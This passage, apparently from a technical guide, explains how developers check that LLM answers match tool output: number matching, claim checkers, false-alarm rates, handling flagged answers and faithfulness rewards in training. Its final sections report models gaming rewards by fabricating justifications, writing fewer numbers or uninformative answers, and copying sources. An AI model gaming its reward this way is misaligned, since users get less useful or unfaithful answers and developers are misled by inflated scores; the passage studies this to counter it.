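5. Flag every other number.

The fourth step handles rounding. "About 1.28 million" passes because it differs from the North's figure of 1,284,310 by 4,310, and the limit is 5,000. "About 1.29 million" fails because it differs by 5,690.

| Draft | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| "The North brought in 1,248,310 from shipped orders." | Flag | Yes |
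| "The West led with about 1.4 million from shipped orders." | Flag | Yes |
| "The three regions brought in 3,335,492 from shipped orders." | Pass | Yes, the total is a permitted computation |
| "The North brought in 948,205 from shipped orders." | Pass | No, this is the South's revenue |
| "Q3 revenue was 1,284,310 in the North, 948,205 in the South and 1,102,977 in the West." | Pass | No, the limit to shipped orders is missing |
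| "The North led with 1,284,310 from shipped orders, driven by strong demand." | Pass | No, the model invented the cause |

A developer can close some of these gaps. If the program compares each number only with the row named in the same sentence, it will catch the South's revenue being reported as the North's. It can also require words from the query, such as "shipped", though it will then flag a draft that uses "dispatched" instead. No version of this check will catch the invented cause, because it contains no number.

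The list of permitted computations has to stay short. The 1,110 values in the 74-row flight table form 615,495 pairs, so if the program allowed the ratio of any two values, almost every whole percentage would match some ratio by chance.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) makes the matching less ambiguous. The model wraps each number in a tag that refers to a specific piece of tool data, and software compares the two under a set rule, such as an exact match. In one example, the model's 5.69% failed the exact-match rule, so the user saw a warning mark next to it.

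An LLM could do the same comparison, but it isn't clearly better than code. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, ran code and an LLM on the same 744 checks. Where they disagreed, a review found the LLM right seven times and the code eight. The code's mistakes all came from parsing speech, which is harder than parsing written digits, while the LLM missed evidence and gave inconsistent verdicts.

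### Checking the claims

A support checker compares the wording of an answer with the source, usually claim by claim. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a study of agents that call tools in parallel, the LLM judge accepts a claim only if the tool results support its entity, source, date, value, relationship, status and important qualifiers. "The North brought in 948,205" fails because the value belongs to another region, and "driven by strong demand" fails because the result mentions no cause. But leaving out the West wouldn't lower the faithfulness score, because omissions count toward a separate judgment of whether the task is complete.

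The smallest checkers are classifiers with a few hundred million parameters. They read the source and the answer together and either score the whole answer or label each token as supported or unsupported. Somewhat larger models can learn to quote the unsupported words. An LLM judge takes the most compute.

Size matters less than training when the source is tool output. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, took correct answers about the output of programmers' tools, such as test reports and file searches, and inserted small errors, for example a wrong version number. The checkers had to mark the wrong characters. These are their F1 scores, with Wikipedia articles for comparison:

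| Checker | Tool output | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 2 billion parameters | 0.719 | 0.817 |
| Trained classifier, 307 million parameters | 0.588 | 0.708 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted as a judge | 0.331 | 0.658 |

The judge's score for marking the exact characters in error was tolerable on articles but half as high on tool output. The 2-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.907 on the easier task of deciding whether an answer to a tool-output request contained any error.

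Ivanov and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ToolHACE, whose answers restate tool results in conversation. The table shows F1 scores in percent for whole answers, by type of error:

| Checker | Distortion | Embellishment | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.2 | 68.9 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 54.7 | 67.9 | 37.8 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 55.8 | 70.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 70.5 | 78.0 | 12.7 |
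| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 92.8 | 96.4 | 93.3 |

The model trained on RAGTruth rarely identified omissions, which makes sense because that dataset has no label for them. A checker built for documents may therefore fail to flag rows missing from an answer.

The result in the last row is probably better than a trained checker would achieve in real use, because the researchers inserted many of the errors themselves and the training examples contain the same kinds of edits as the test. They also had to remove clues that gave errors away. In the original data, 99% of the answers that offered an impossible action ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like", and length alone revealed some other errors. A trained checker could still be relying on clues that nobody noticed.

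Scores are lower on errors that models made on their own. In *TPA* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human labels on 82% of 450 RAGTruth answers. The claim-by-claim checker in *RT4CHART* (Yu, 2026) found 71.8% of the faulty answers in one test set, and 84.5% of its flags were right. Yu also relabeled RAGTruth and found 1.68 times more errors than the original annotators, so some flags counted as false alarms in older tests may have been correct.

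Checkers also transfer poorly from one kind of material to another. *RAGognizer* (2026) measured how often a checker rates a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where guessing gives 50%. LettuceDetect, a checker trained on RAGTruth, scored 91.9% on that collection's questions but 61% to 77% on three other collections. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that every checker it tested did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters, with F1 dropping by 0.09 to 0.23.

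### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct, and it misses the other 10 wrong answers.

If e, s and f again stand for the error rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate,

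share of flags that are right = s·e / (s·e + f·(1 − e))

The same checker looks very different depending on how often the model errs:

| Wrong answers | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are right | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 89% | 100 |
| 20% | 240 | 67% | 40 |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 2 |

Many test sets resemble the top row. About half of the new examples from Kovács and colleagues contain an error, so a checker can look precise on them and still produce mostly false alarms in a product that rarely makes errors. On a balanced test, even a useless checker can get a respectable score. On the Kovács code examples, the popular checker MiniCheck-7B caught every faulty answer and had an F1 of 0.67, but its precision was only 0.50, which means it flagged practically everything.

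The checker in the worked example is also more accurate than many real ones. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, is 85%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports balanced accuracies of 73.8% to 77.4% for a range of small trained checkers and large general models.

Even so, the checker is useful. If the application removes every flagged answer, only 10 of the remaining 865 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.2%. This also removes 95 correct answers, but a developer can reduce that number by setting a stricter threshold for flagging. If that lowered the false-alarm rate to 2% and the catch rate to 60%, the checker would flag 30 wrong answers and 19 correct ones, and miss 20 errors.

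Developers have to choose the threshold using their own data. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) warns that a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of errors on one dataset and 60% on another.

### What to do with a flagged answer

The choice depends on what happens to the 95 good answers as well as the 40 bad ones:

| Response to a flag | Effect on the 40 wrong answers | Effect on the 95 right answers |
|---|---|---|
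| Regenerate | A new draft is often right, but some errors recur | Users wait longer, and the new draft may contain an error |
| Repair the flagged words | The error disappears if the checker marked the right words | A correct detail may disappear |
| Show the raw result as well | Users can find the right value | Users see an extra table |
| Withhold the answer | The error misleads nobody | Users get no answer for no good reason |

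Regenerating a rejected answer works well for occasional slips, since a model that misread a table once may read it correctly the next time. But each new draft is another chance for an error to get past the checker. If the model always gets a question wrong and the checker misses 20% of wrong drafts, independently each time, the probability that at least one of four drafts passes is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

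Developers need a limit on retries and a safe fallback for answers that still fail. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026) describes a system that scores transcripts of memory tests to detect Alzheimer's disease. When its checker finds an error, it returns a description of the problem and the model tries again, up to three times. After that, the system accepts the result even if it failed every check, when it could have sent it to a person instead.

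Repairing a draft keeps its good parts. Deleting "driven by strong demand" leaves a correct sentence about the North, but deletion can't restore a missing region. For longer texts, a model can rewrite the section. The research-report system built by Liu and colleagues splits each section at its citations, has a model list the unsupported claims, and revises the section to fix them. It merges and polishes the sections after this check, which may be one reason five of the 50 numbers in their audit still didn't match the database. Checking the numbers in the finished text would have taken little extra work.

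When a checker flags an answer about a short table, showing the raw result is the best default, because a false alarm then does the user almost no harm. A document assistant could regenerate the answer once with the checker's criticism in the prompt, then quote the passage if the new answer also fails. Withholding the answer makes sense for a drug dose or a payment, where a wrong answer is worse than none. The system should then tell the user plainly that the answer failed the check, much as named failure states help models report broken tools.

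### Rewarding faithful answers

Developers can also train the model to make fewer errors. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, faithfulness can get worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence. When the reward depended only on correct answers, the model's rate of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When the reward also depended on support from the evidence, the rate fell to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy.

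*GRACE* (2026) found the same tension in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Rewarding task performance improved the model's answers but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, built a reward around numbers. One model plays three roles. As the Solver, it writes an answer from retrieved documents. As the Proposer, it turns each important number in that answer into a question. As the Checker, it answers those questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's text. The reward is

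R = 0 if every number matches the Checker's answer, and −1 otherwise

If the Solver wrote "The North brought in 948,205 from shipped orders", the Proposer would ask how much the North brought in from shipped orders. The Checker would find 1,284,310, and the answer would lose a point. This catches a figure given for the wrong region, which a simple number check misses. Li and colleagues hide the draft from the Checker because a model that sees a claim tends to confirm it. A checker in a finished product could work the same way.

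They trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, without any human-written answers. A larger model then judged how often its answers agreed with the source:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 71.3% | 86.7% |
| RAGTruth, descriptions from structured data | 48.7% | 72.7% |
| RAGTruth, answers from passages | 63.3% | 83.5% |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 85.2% |

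The gains are large, but the exact figures are uncertain. The researchers reported results for the version of the model that scored best on these same tests, which favors the method. In another comparison in the paper, the untrained model scores only 28.7% on structured data and the trained one 58.7%. The reward also ignores claims without numbers, so it does not directly penalize invented causes.

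### Shorter answers and more copying

A model can avoid errors by writing less. Under the reward in MARCH, an answer with no numbers contains nothing that can mismatch, so it gets the top score. Li and colleagues saw the number of questions per answer fall during training, which they call a "less said, less leaked" strategy. Requiring the Proposer to ask at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

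*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes models that learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers. The researchers tried adding a reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but the judge kept preferring the shorter answers, perhaps because the original ones contained so many errors. Rewarding detail has its own risk, because an answer can be detailed and accurate but have little to do with the question, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out.

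Models can also score well by copying, and some researchers encourage this. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to prefer answers made largely of fragments from the source. For Llama 3 8B, the median share of an answer's tokens that belonged to copied fragments (copy coverage) was 0.84, compared with 0.55 when the researchers only told the model to rely on the source. The median answer shrank from 199 tokens to 126.

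After training, the copying model followed documents that contradict common knowledge 92.8% of the time, up from 67.1% with the instruction alone. The training required only 365 samples.

Copying helps less when the source doesn't state the answer outright. Long and colleagues split a set of medical questions by whether experts had agreed on the answer at once or had to negotiate:

| Model | Clear evidence, instruction only | Clear evidence, trained to copy | Ambiguous evidence, instruction only | Ambiguous evidence, trained to copy |
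|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.5% | 86.9% | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 84.6% | 46.4% | 44.9% |

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats copying as a way of gaming the reward. It cites earlier research on AI search engines in which answers with more precise citations copied more from their sources and seemed less useful to readers. The paper also finds that common defenses only move the problem elsewhere.

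Training a model to be faithful can also make it slightly less accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained with an added reward for answers supported by the source was more faithful but slightly less accurate on average than one rewarded only for correct answers. *MedAgent-R1* found no such loss of accuracy, so the trade-off probably depends on the task and on how the reward combines the two goals.

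Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters and tested them on passages of text, so their results may not carry over to frontier models or long tables. The automatic scores behind the rewards also miss some errors. *MedAgent-R1* acknowledges that its measure can miss misleading emphasis and dropped caveats. A developer who trains for faithfulness should also track answer length, copy coverage and the share of needed facts that each answer includes, because the faithfulness score can rise while answers become less useful.
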